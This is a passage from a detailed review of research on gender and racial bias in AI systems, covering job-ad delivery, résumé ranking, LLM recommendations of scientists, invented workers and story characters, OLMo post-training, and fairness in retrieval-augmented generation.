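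The pairing rules out qualifications as an explanation, but not differences in interest. Men may respond more to advertisements from Domino's, and a platform that optimises for clicks would then show those advertisements to men more often. Women would still hear about fewer of the jobs they could do. Facebook had already stopped employers from targeting by age or gender after lawsuits, but that rule does not restrict the delivery algorithm.

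### Résumés ranked by embeddings

An advertisement auction determines who sees a job, whereas candidate ranking determines whom an employer sees. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B. They used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and put a first name typical of Black women, Black men, White women or White men at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans.

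For each job, they selected the 10% of résumés whose embeddings lay closest to the description and tested whether one group appeared more often than another. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison:

| Comparison | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group |
|---|---|---|
| White names and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Men's names and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
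| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% |

These percentages count statistically significant results, so a small but reliable difference is weighted the same as a large one. They do not mean that a White applicant has an 85% chance of beating a Black one. The preference for men's names is also less robust than it looks, because women's names came out ahead more often than men's in the comparisons within each race.

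The preferences did not follow the makeup of the workforce. The models preferred women's names only in engineering, sales, and marketing and sales management, although women are only 15% of engineers in the US figures. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models favour some groups by default, which would shift results towards those groups rather than exaggerate existing differences in the workforce.

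Much of the racial gap may come from how common the names are. The main test used White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in the Dolma text collection, to reflect the relative size of the two populations. When the White names were as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names winning 51.9% of the tests and White names 22.2%.

Neither version is simply the correct one. A penalty for rare names would still hurt Black applicants in real hiring, and it would be a direct way for under-representation in text to affect a shortlist. The second test could also have changed more than frequency, because its rarer White names include Wilbert and Bennie, which may suggest an older applicant. The finding that White men beat Black men every time comes from the first set of names, and Wilson and Caliskan did not repeat that comparison with the second.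 Frequency probably does not explain the gap between Black women and Black men, whose names were about equally common.

Removing names would not solve the problem, because other words carry similar information. *National Origin Discrimination in Deep-learning-powered Automated Resume Screening* (2023) found bias by national origin in the automated matching of résumés and job postings from China, India and Malaysia. Giving less weight to the words most associated with one country made the matching fairer and more accurate.

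### What later tests of language models found

Newer studies often ask a chatbot to judge résumés instead of comparing embeddings, and they do not find a general preference for White men. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), models gave yes-or-no decisions on résumés that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest OpenAI chat model in the results, was the only one that favoured White names or favoured men. It favoured men by 1.9 percentage points, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gender gap.

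Models that favoured Black names more strongly also tended to favour women. The paper suggests that training meant to make models behave well may have pushed both preferences in the same direction. If so, the results are weak evidence about embedding models, which developers train for a different purpose.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without names. Adding a name lowered the scores some models gave and raised the scores others gave, and the effect depended on the résumé. One model gave an underqualified candidate for a fraud-related job a lower score when the résumé had a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or White person. An audit that compared only these groups with each other could miss a penalty that applied to all of them.

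The wording of the job posting matters too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in a posting from 1 to 10. When the posting contained coded language that signals exclusion, Black personas gave the lowest ratings, 6.8 for both women and men. Gender made almost no difference within any racial group, whereas in Wilson and Caliskan's tests Black women did much better than Black men, but the two tasks are very different. A model playing a job seeker is also weak evidence of how real applicants react.

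### A public employment agency in Barcelona

All these résumé tests are simulations. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined real records of about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022 from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. An analyst at the agency turns an employer's requirements into keywords and filters, and the commercial platform TalentClue returns matching profiles. The analyst then draws up a shortlist, from which the employer chooses.

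Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not significant. The shortlists looked less equal:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pay of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
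| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's was below 0.80, which US regulators treat as a warning sign, although Spanish law has no such threshold. Men's lead was smaller in every younger age group. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27% of the matched candidates but 15% of those shortlisted, while in healthcare their majority grew. Fifteen of the 20 sectors showed no significant change, so the exaggeration of gender imbalances was limited to a few sectors.

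Galdón-Clavell argues that overall parity concealed these gaps. That is true of the hiring figures, but they are the least reliable part of the record because the agency does not systematically collect results from employers. A gap in shortlisting, however, was visible in the yearly totals without any breakdown by pay or hours. It narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The share of candidates shortlisted halved over the same period, so the narrowing may partly reflect tougher competition for everyone.

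Other groups fared worse, but the evidence for this is weaker. Spanish candidates reached a shortlist 10.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% for those from other EU countries, but the records don't include language skills. Non-binary candidates had a rate of 3.5%, based on only 285 entries. The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

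The audit does not show whether TalentClue, the analysts or the pool of candidates caused the gaps. The platform's ranking method is secret even from the agency, and nobody recorded which keywords or filters the analysts used. The available filters include sex and age. The records also lack the candidates' qualifications and experience. Galdón-Clavell rules out women's preferences as the cause of the full-time gap because analysts choose the vacancies, but an analyst might know that a candidate wants shorter hours and choose accordingly. Saving each search with the profiles it returned and left out would let a future auditor compare the platform's selection with the analyst's.

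## Whom do language models name or describe when the choice is left to them?

Search engines and hiring platforms choose from existing pages or people, while a chatbot that answers from memory generates its own answers. If a user asks for five leading physicists, it gives names that its training made likely, and if the user asks for a story about a nurse, it makes up the nurse. Researchers can check the physicists against publication records. There is no correct demographic mix for invented nurses, so researchers compare them with the workforce or with characters that people invent.

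Language models mostly name men and people who are already well known when they recommend real scientists, but when recent models invent workers, they often describe women, even in some jobs that men dominate.

### Real scientists

Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open-weight models, which anyone can download, to recommend physicists. The models had to name top experts in a field, influential scientists in a discipline, scientists from a given period or career stage, and a counterpart for a particular scientist. The researchers checked the answers against the American Physical Society's records and OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. Their paper is the first of three titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*. In the second, Espín-Noboa and Méndez extended the audit to 22 models.

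Most of the names belonged to real scientists, though Computer Weekly reports that some models invented people, particularly in long lists. Accuracy fell when a prompt specified a field, period or career stage. Most of the scientists listed were men. The lists included too few Asian scientists and too many White ones, and they favoured senior, productive and highly cited researchers.

The evidence of amplification is clearer for race than for gender. Barolo and colleagues write that the models replicated the existing gender imbalance, which suggests that the models copied the publication record. The third paper makes a stronger claim, describing the same result as over-representation of men. On race, both papers report that White scientists appeared more often than expected from the publication record.

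### Does it matter who is asking?

In that third paper, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) varied the person asking. Each prompt told the model that it was either a PhD student looking for an adviser or a director looking for staff, in Canada, Ecuador, Germany, Japan or South Africa. They also varied the language (English, Spanish or German), the discipline, the career stage and the number of names. They ran 2,160 prompts ten times on each of 43 models, 928,800 queries in all, and compared the answers with 6.7 million scholars in six disciplines. They inferred gender and ethnicity from names, a method with the weaknesses described earlier.

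The country in which a prompt was set accounted for 24% of the variation in the lists' ethnic diversity and 31% in their geographic diversity, while the language and the role hardly mattered. Prompts set in Japan produced the least diverse lists and the most highly cited scholars. The researchers suggest that databases may merge people whose names look identical in the Latin alphabet, which would give one "Zhang Wei" the citations of several.

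Some of this variation is reasonable. A student in Japan may well want an adviser in Japan, and the prompt did not say where the scholars should work. A list that suits this student would score badly on diversity, and on parity with the world's scholars, without treating anyone unfairly. The lower accuracy of the lists for South Africa is harder to defend.

In the audit, asking for ten names instead of one raised gender parity by about 0.20, but much of that increase is arithmetic, because a single name can't reflect a mixed population. If women were 30% of the scholars in a field and a system drew names at random, its average gender parity would be 0.58 with one name and 0.89 with ten. Longer lists were also less accurate. Among the real scholars named, the share who worked in the requested field fell by about 42 percentage points.

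The choice of model made little difference to who appeared. It accounted for only 2–7% of the variation the researchers could explain in the four main measures of representation. Larger models and those with built-in reasoning were more accurate, but their lists weren't more representative. The similarity between models suggests a common cause, and fame is an obvious candidate.

### How much does fame explain?

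In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model GLM to name 50 important scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence, and found no evidence that the models disproportionately recommended men, White scholars or people from developed countries.

Tian and colleagues compared each list with 50 scholars they had selected as important based on citations and their own judgement, but Barolo and colleagues used broader publication records as their baseline. Both findings can be correct if the gap lies mainly between famous scientists and everyone else.

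As an invented example, suppose women are 20% of all physicists who publish, 10% of the most cited physicists and 8% of the physicists a model names. Women's share of the names is 12 points below their share of all who publish, but only 2 points below their share of the most cited. Fame would then account for 10 of the 12 points, and an auditor who used the most cited physicists as the baseline might reasonably report no bias by the model.

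Tian and colleagues' test could also have missed a fairly large gap. If a benchmark of 50 scholars included 10 women, a shortfall in a single list of 50 would be significant on a standard test only if the list included 3 women or fewer. The models were also unreliable guides to the field. When the researchers asked for important papers instead of people, at most 20% of a model's recommendations were correct by the study's criteria.

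*Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Liu, Elekes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models recognised physicists from a dataset of 100,000. Recognition rose strongly with citations. The models recognised women, and researchers from Africa, Asia and Latin America, significantly less often.

*Remembering unequally* (2026) had three models list researchers' co-authors. This tests memory more directly, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's view of who is important. The models again did better for highly cited researchers, although the results were more even in clinical medicine and for parts of Africa. A model trained on little text about someone will have trouble naming them, even if it learned no preference for men.

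Fame is itself unequal, so this explanation doesn't make the lists fair. Physics Today's *Physics papers authored by women are cited less than those by men* describes a study in which papers by men cited recent papers by men about 2% more than expected and recent papers by women 6% less. Papers with a woman among the main authors cited women 3% more than expected and men 1% less.

These differences are too small to explain a large gap by themselves, but seniority adds to them. In the US biology census described earlier, women made up a much smaller share of full professors than of assistant professors. A model that named senior biologists more often would name fewer women even if it treated women and men of the same rank alike. An auditor would have to compare women and men with similar citations and career lengths to find out how much of the gap remains after accounting for fame.

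### Invented workers

Fame can't explain whom a model invents. One large audit of invented workers is by van der Linden and colleagues, who asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to "Generate a profile for" someone in each of 41 US occupations. They report more than 1.5 million profiles. (The numbers they give for each model and occupation add up to about 1.27 million, but this makes no difference to the results.)

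The models usually gave all or nearly all the people in a job the same gender. In the typical occupation, every profile from DeepSeek and Mistral had the same gender, as did 99% of those from GPT-4 and 89% of those from Gemini. This resembles always giving the most likely answer, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model's majority gender was the opposite of the real workforce's. In 20 of those 27, the model described mostly women in a job held mostly by men. Women are 23% of US chefs, but between 59% and 100% of the chefs that the four models described. Women were 78% of the engineers Gemini described, compared with 15% in the workforce.

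We therefore learn little about gender from an average over all occupations. By a simple average, the models slightly over-represented women. In a regression that pooled the models, women were under-represented by 6 points at the median occupation, but in separate regressions they were over-represented for three of the four models. When the models make nearly every job all women or all men, a few jobs near the middle can probably determine whether women appear over- or under-represented overall.

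The results for race were more consistent. On average, White workers' share was 31 points too low and Black workers' share 9 points too low, while Hispanic workers' share was 17 points too high and Asian workers' share 12 points too high. Percentage points hide how unequal these losses were. Converting the pooled regression back into shares gives the following picture at each group's median occupation:

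| Group | Share of workers | Predicted share of profiles | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 79% | 47% | 0.24 |
| Black | 11% | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| Hispanic | 18% | 28% | 1.7 |
| Asian | 4% | 8% | 1.8 |

When language models choose whom to describe, Black workers are almost absent from a typical occupation and appear mainly in a few, such as security guard and bus driver. Asian workers dominate some professions. Mistral overrepresented them among biologists by 87 percentage points.

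The figure for White workers is less reliable because the official statistics and the models count people differently. US employment statistics treat Hispanic origin as separate from race, so most Hispanic workers also count as White. The models gave fewer than 1% of their workers more than one label, so workers labelled Hispanic were almost never also labelled White. Adding the Hispanic profiles to the White ones would raise the predicted White share to as much as 74%, close to the official 79%. This calculation is rough, since the two medians come from different occupations, but it suggests that much of the apparent shortage of White workers comes from the labels. The difference in counting also weakens the paper's claim that the models nearly erased people of mixed race, but it does little to explain the near-absence of Black workers.

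An average across occupations can hide large skews within individual ones. Gemini's profiles were almost as racially varied overall as the real workforce, but 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96% of its cooks were Hispanic.

The audit used one prompt wording, and other wordings could give different mixes. But a user usually needs only one or two profiles, so the default matters even if a different prompt would change it. Designers who each ask for one imaginary truck driver will nearly all get a man, and none of them will see the pattern that an auditor sees across thousands of profiles.

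### Women in stories about work

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a character in each of 106 occupations. Each model wrote 75 openings per occupation, and the researchers inferred the characters' gender from their names. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in five. In every model, the average share of men across occupations was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in the US workforce.

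This strong shift towards women left the stereotypes largely in place. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most female to most male in the stories, then compared this order with US employment figures and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seemed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the proportion of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. All ten models matched the ratings better than they matched the employment figures. For Gemma 2 27B, tau was 0.72 for the ratings and 0.62 for employment. Ignoring ties, the stories put about 86% of pairs in the same order as the ratings and 81% in the same order as the employment figures.

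The difference was much smaller for GPT-4o (0.57 and 0.54). The employment figures also sometimes combine jobs that the ratings separate, such as writers and authors, which may have weakened the figures' match with the stories. The study is therefore good evidence that the models kept a stereotypical order, but weaker evidence that they follow people's beliefs about jobs more closely than they follow the actual workforce.

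These stories include plenty of women overall, but a carpenter in them is still much less likely than a secretary to be a woman. An audit that measured only average representation could miss this difference.

### Animal stories

Language models almost never make the animals in their stories female. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a short passage in which an animal says that it must go somewhere. They collected 23,800 stories, using seven animals, four destinations and several temperature settings. In 57.2% of the stories, the model called the animal "it" or repeated a name such as "the bear". The animal was male in 40.6% and female in 2.2% (513 stories).

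For comparison, 1,327 readers of the online publication The Pudding completed nearly the same passage. They made 39.8% of the animals male and 13.4% female. The last column of the table leaves out neutral animals:

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Female share of all animals | Female share of animals with a gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
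| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Human readers | 46.7% | 13.4% | 25% |

Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than human readers to create a female animal. But the readers' animals always went to the river. When the models' animals also went there, 2.8% were female, so a like-for-like comparison gives a factor of about five. The models' river stories had about a fifth fewer male animals and four fifths fewer female animals than the readers' stories.

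The researchers argue that neutral language contributes to the erasure of female characters. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that AI companies use neutral language to avoid gender bias when a character's gender is unclear, but adds that outsiders can only test the models and cannot see how the companies built them.

The table only partly supports this argument. Mistral used neutral wording very often and wrote almost no female animals. OLMo 3 used it even more often, yet the share of females among its gendered animals was close to the human figure. GPT-5.1 and Gemini used it least, and nearly all their gendered animals were male. Neutral wording reduces the number of characters identified as female, but something else must explain why the gendered characters are so often male.

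Human writing is one possible source. According to UW News, Walsh's earlier study of 300 popular children's books found that most of the common animals were usually male, and over 90% of frogs and wolves were. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pudding readers presumably grew up with similar books and still wrote far more female animals than the models did.

Both story studies included GPT-4o. Its human characters were women far more often than real workers are, but it gave animals male pronouns about 14 times as often as female ones. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they suspected that developers had paid less attention to them than to doctors or flight attendants. The contrast is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't prove it.

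### From the training text to the finished model

To find out where these leanings begin, researchers need a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few such models. Its base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training follows, including the two stages mentioned earlier, supervised fine-tuning on example replies and preference training on pairs of better and worse replies.

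Thaler and colleagues followed women's share of gendered text from the Dolma collection through three versions of OLMo 7B. They asked each version about 220 occupations, with prompts that left gender out, and generated more than 3 million replies in total. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower women's share was in the replies than in Dolma:

| Type of occupation | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
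|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Average | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The base model made the shortage of women worse, and post-training more than reversed it, so the abstract's statement that models amplify the bias in the data holds only for the base model. Post-training added many more women in science than in construction or repair, and jobs that people associate with men still had relatively few.

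The fine-tuning data may explain part of the change. Its gendered words were 61% male and 39% female, closer to balance than Dolma's. But imitating that mix alone would not make women the majority in most occupations.

Preference training can change how often a model writes about men and women in a way that simple word counts don't show, because the model learns from the difference between two replies. In the preference data, both the better and the worse replies used more male words than female ones, but the imbalance was 12.8% in the better replies and 20.4% in the worse ones. A model trained towards the better replies and away from the worse ones could therefore learn to write about women more. Thaler and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they didn't test it by training a model on different pairs.

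The base model had to continue sentences such as "On a typical day, the…", while the later versions had to describe a specific person. This change of prompt could explain some of the jump from the base model to the fine-tuned one, but not the further rise from 10.5 to 27.1 points, because both of those versions got the same type of prompt.

### What post-training changes, and what it leaves in place

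Gadhia and colleagues ran a similar study on OLMo 3, a newer model family whose training includes an additional stage that rewards answers software can check, such as solutions to maths problems. They had four versions of the 7-billion-parameter model write 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the person's gender. Another model then labelled each character's gender. Its labels were correct 90.5% of the time on a separate set of stories whose prompts did state the gender.

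The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after the final stage. If the base model made 50% of the characters in some job women, these ratios would correspond to 70%, 73% and 76% after the three stages. If it started at 10%, they would correspond to 20%, 24% and 26%.

All three versions clearly differed from the base model, but the evidence for a steady rise is weaker because the 95% confidence intervals for their odds ratios overlap heavily, running from 1.72 to 3.11 for the first stage and from 2.14 to 4.62 for the last. The base model also received a different type of prompt from the other three, as in the earlier OLMo study.

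Occupation affected a person's gender in the models' output far more than post-training did. Averaged over the four versions, the odds that a secretary was a woman were more than a thousand times those for a carpenter, while post-training roughly tripled the overall odds that a person was a woman. After post-training, the models gave most jobs a higher share of women than the US workforce has, but the most male-dominated jobs remained an exception. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models, and here researchers could observe it developing within one model family.

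Unlike the first OLMo, the base version of OLMo 3 over-represented women compared with the workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered. The models' training data and the studies' prompts both differed, so the reason for the difference is unclear, but the result means that post-training isn't the only source of the shift towards women. Chen and colleagues had attributed the shift to post-training after finding that 82% of the characters generated by GPT-2 XL, an older model that had no post-training, were men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from modern models in size and training data, so the OLMo studies are a better test of post-training's effect.

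The stories included more women, but did not portray them in as varied a way as men. When the prompt stated the gender, content about men was 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied after each post-training stage than in the base model. For women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after supervised fine-tuning, and there was no significant increase after the later stages.

The fine-tuning data does not easily explain the rise in women. As reported earlier, it had 7.7% more female words than male words, so a model that simply copied that imbalance would have odds of about 1.08 to 1, far too low to explain odds that more than doubled. Copying the way the data mentions occupations would have shifted the odds toward men, since most of those mentions were of men.

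The models' outputs therefore don't simply match the word counts in the data, but the data could still influence them, because a model can learn much from examples that word counts leave out. If the example replies tended to use women as invented characters and men as historical figures, a model could learn to invent women even from a collection with nearly equal numbers of male and female words. Researchers could test this by changing the characters in the example replies, repeating the fine-tuning and checking whether the mix of characters in new stories changed, but neither OLMo study did so.

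## What happens when a language model answers from retrieved documents?

In retrieval-augmented generation, who is represented in the retrieved documents can affect the answer more than the language model's own biases do. Retrieval can therefore make answers more or less skewed, depending on which documents the collection contains and which are ranked first.

### From the knowledge base to the answer

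Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the balance of women and men at each step of the process. (This is a different Zhao from the one who led the 2017 study of image labels.) Their knowledge base holds the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about historical figures, so it shares Wikipedia's shortage of women. They wrote 220 questions, four for each of 55 occupations, and each question offers a choice between a man and a woman. For example, the choices for a philosopher whose work had impact are Plato and Susanne Langer. Both answers are acceptable, so a system with no gender preference would choose women about half the time.

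The score at each step is women's share minus men's share. It runs from −1 (all men) to +1 (all women), and 0 means equal numbers. If the model answers every question, women's share is (1 + score) / 2.

| Step | Score | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles in the knowledge base | −0.491 | 25% | 75% |
| First profile retrieved for each question | −0.800 | 10% | 90% |
| Llama's answers without documents | −0.073 | 46% | 54% |
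| Llama's answers with one document | −0.800 | 10% | 90% |

The knowledge base had three men for every woman, and the retriever amplified that skew to nine men for every woman. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, then gave answers with the same mix as the retrieved profiles. Women made up 46% of its answers when it had no documents, and adding a single document cut that share to 10%.

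The paper doesn't explain why the retriever favoured men. Because only the top result is kept, a small gap in relevance scores could have a large effect. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The four questions about an occupation may often fetch the same profile, but even 55 random draws from the knowledge base would produce so few women only about 1% of the time.

The prompt told the models to choose "based on the CONTEXT", meaning the retrieved documents. A model following this instruction should prefer whichever candidate the documents support, so Llama's result may reflect instruction-following more than the model's own bias, though the user would see mostly men in either case. A prompt that also let the model use its own knowledge might have produced a smaller drop.

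Retrieval had the opposite effect in a second test, about politics. Using a knowledge base with equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements reduced the model's own liberal skew. Llama chose the liberal answer 86% of the time without documents and 65% of the time with one document.

### More documents and more refusals

Zhao and colleagues tested four models with up to five documents. The next table gives men's share of the questions each model answered, which we can calculate from the scores and refusal rates:

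| Model | No documents | One | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 90% | 90% | 88% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63% | 90% | 88% | 82% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | No answers | 89% | 89% | 82% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% of 7 answers | 89% | 93% | 96% | 95% |

Extra documents made the answers of Llama, Qwen and Mistral less skewed, perhaps because a longer list is more likely to include a woman. But even with five documents, Llama and Qwen chose men more often than with none.

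Gemma's score also moved closer to zero, from −0.673 with one document to −0.418 with five, but only because it refused more questions. A refusal counts as zero, and Gemma's refusals rose from 14.5% to 53.6% of the questions. Men's share of its actual answers went up, and with five documents it chose a woman in only 5 of 102. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a system that refused every question would get a perfect score of zero.

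Retrieval also made models more likely to answer. Mistral refused all 220 questions without documents, but only 0.9% of them with one document. A developer who tested Mistral only without retrieval would see it decline to choose between the man and the woman, and could miss how it behaves with retrieval.

### Predicting the answer from the documents

To correct the skew, a developer needs to know how much each document affects the answer. Zhao and colleagues controlled how often each position in the list held a profile of a woman. In one setting, for example, the first profile was of a woman 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. They ran the questions under 36 such settings for two documents and 243 for five, then fitted a linear model:

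answer score = b + w₁·E₁ + w₂·E₂ + …

E₁ is the score of the documents in first position, and w₁ is how strongly the model responds to them. The constant b is the predicted answer score when the documents in every position are balanced.

Suppose w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.3 and b = −0.1 (invented values). If the documents in both positions score −0.8, the predicted answer score is −0.74, or 87% men. Balanced documents give an answer score of −0.1, or 55% men. To balance the answers, the documents must score +0.125, so about 56% of them must be about women.

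With two documents, the formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in gender scores for all four models, on settings that were not used to fit it. With five documents, it remained accurate for Llama but accounted for only 40% of the variation for Gemma. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Gemma's refusals are part of the reason. In the formula, a document can only push the answer towards a woman or a man, but a real document can also make the model decline to answer. The formula also assumes that documents act independently, whereas a fifth profile of a man may add little to the effect of the first four.

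The weights differed between models. On the gender questions, Llama relied most on the first documents and Qwen more on later ones. A ranking that gives women fair exposure to human readers, who look mainly at the top, could therefore still give them little influence on Qwen's answers. With five documents, some weights were negative, so putting a woman in one of those positions slightly lowered the predicted share of women in the answers. The paper suggests redundant or conflicting documents as a possible cause.

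### How FARO chooses documents

Zhao and colleagues use these weights in an algorithm called FARO, short for Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization. It starts with the 20 most relevant profiles for each question and adjusts their relevance scores:

- For a woman's profile, adjusted relevance = relevance + bonus × w.
- For a man's profile, adjusted relevance = relevance − bonus × w.

Here, w is the weight of the position that the profile would fill. With a bonus of 0.05 and a weight of 0.4, a woman's profile rises by 0.02 and a man's falls by 0.02. A woman's profile with a relevance of 0.81 would then overtake a man's with 0.84.

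FARO finds the best arrangement of profiles for each question, then uses the linear formula to predict the average answer score. It repeats this for 81 bonus sizes, including negative ones, which favour men. It then keeps the most relevant selection with a predicted score between −0.1 and +0.1. If the model never refuses to answer, that range corresponds to 45–55% women.

The table shows the actual gender scores before and after FARO:

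| Model | Two documents | Three documents | Five documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.800 → 0.018 | −0.755 → −0.082 | −0.664 → −0.132 |
| Qwen | −0.755 → −0.018 | −0.645 → −0.082 | −0.482 → −0.091 |
| Mistral | −0.764 → 0.077 | −0.623 → −0.041 | −0.495 → −0.155 |
| Gemma | −0.486 → −0.086 | −0.468 → −0.095 | −0.418 → −0.250 |

Nine of the 12 results met the target. For Llama with two documents, women's share of the answers rose from 10% to 51%. All three misses were with five documents. FARO chooses the most relevant selection that it predicts will meet the target, so its predictions will often be close to −0.1, where a small error is enough to miss. Aiming for a narrower range might help. The paper doesn't report refusals after FARO, so some of Gemma's improvement could come from refusing more often.

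FARO's selections lost some relevance. On a scale where 1 is the most relevant of the 20 profiles and 0 the least, they scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, kept about as much relevance but met the gender target in only six of the 12 cases. We can't tell from either result whether answers became less accurate, because every question had two acceptable answers.

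A more serious weakness is that FARO balances only the average over all questions, which can hide exaggerated stereotypes in individual occupations. FARO might even make them worse, because swapping a man's profile for a woman's probably loses the least relevance in occupations where the knowledge base has many women. Scores for each occupation would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only totals.

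### Why a neutral retriever may not be enough

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) gave models 145 test questions that let them name anyone, such as one asking for a famous athlete known for breaking records. Another language model judged whether each document or answer was about a woman or a man, and the scores again run from −1 to +1.

Without documents, the six models scored between −0.51 and −0.67. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.52, compared with only −0.073 in the forced choice. The questions differ, but the contrast suggests that the forced choice, which always offers a woman's name, hides much of the skew that appears when the model has to supply a name itself.

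The retriever scored −0.25, so it was less skewed than any of the models. But adding its top document barely changed the models' answers, which remained skewed, with scores between −0.51 and −0.66.

Kim and colleagues then retrained the retriever many times, varying how strongly it favoured documents about women, and connected 20 versions to each model. The answer score rose in a nearly straight line as the retriever's score rose. For the three Llama models, the answer score reached zero when the retriever scored between +0.32 and +0.38. If every document is about a woman or a man, that range corresponds to roughly two documents about women for every one about a man.

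A straight line between the two reported points for Llama 8B gives an answer score of about −0.37 with a neutral retriever, which means the model would still name about two men for every woman. The constant b in the earlier formula represents this preference, and the retrieved documents have to lean towards women to cancel it out.

The retraining had little effect on the quality of the retriever's results. On a standard test of first-result quality, the versions that balanced the answers scored between 0.519 and 0.528, compared with 0.526 for the original. A retriever with 109 million parameters could also offset the bias of a Llama model with 405 billion, so this approach takes much less compute than retraining the language model.

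The right setting depends on the language model and the task, though. A developer who replaced the model would have to retest the whole system, and Kim and colleagues don't offer a way to find the right retriever without such tests. Their experiments also used only one document per question. The method in the forced-choice study extends to several documents and leaves the retriever unchanged, but it requires a group label for every document.

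### Stereotypes with and without retrieval

The experiments so far measure whom a model names. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, instead asked seven models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped sentences about race, age, gender, disability and other characteristics. The table shows how often the models agreed, first without documents and then with web pages found by a keyword retriever or an embedding retriever:

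| Model | No documents | Keyword retriever | Embedding retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 40.7% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 37.4% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Retrieval made the three small models worse and the other four better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to size, arguing that small models are less able to recognise bias in the retrieved documents. Results from seven models made by different companies can't establish that size is the cause, but the comparison between the Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters supports this explanation.

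The paper also concludes that the choice of retriever matters little, but the results for the smallest model are hard to reconcile with that. When this model used Wikipedia instead of web pages, it agreed with 16.7% of the stereotypes under the keyword retriever and 43.1% under the embedding retriever.

The effect also varied between groups. With web pages and the embedding retriever, Llama 3 8B's agreement with stereotypes about race rose from 4% to 15%, and with those about age from 10% to 48%. The age figures come from only 63 sentences, but an increase from 6 to 30 is too large to dismiss as chance.

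Every sentence in the test was a stereotype, so the results can't distinguish a model that became more prejudiced from one that became more likely to answer yes to any sentence. This is a particular concern for the smallest Llama, which answered yes to almost nothing before retrieval. Testing the same models on harmless sentences would help separate the two explanations.

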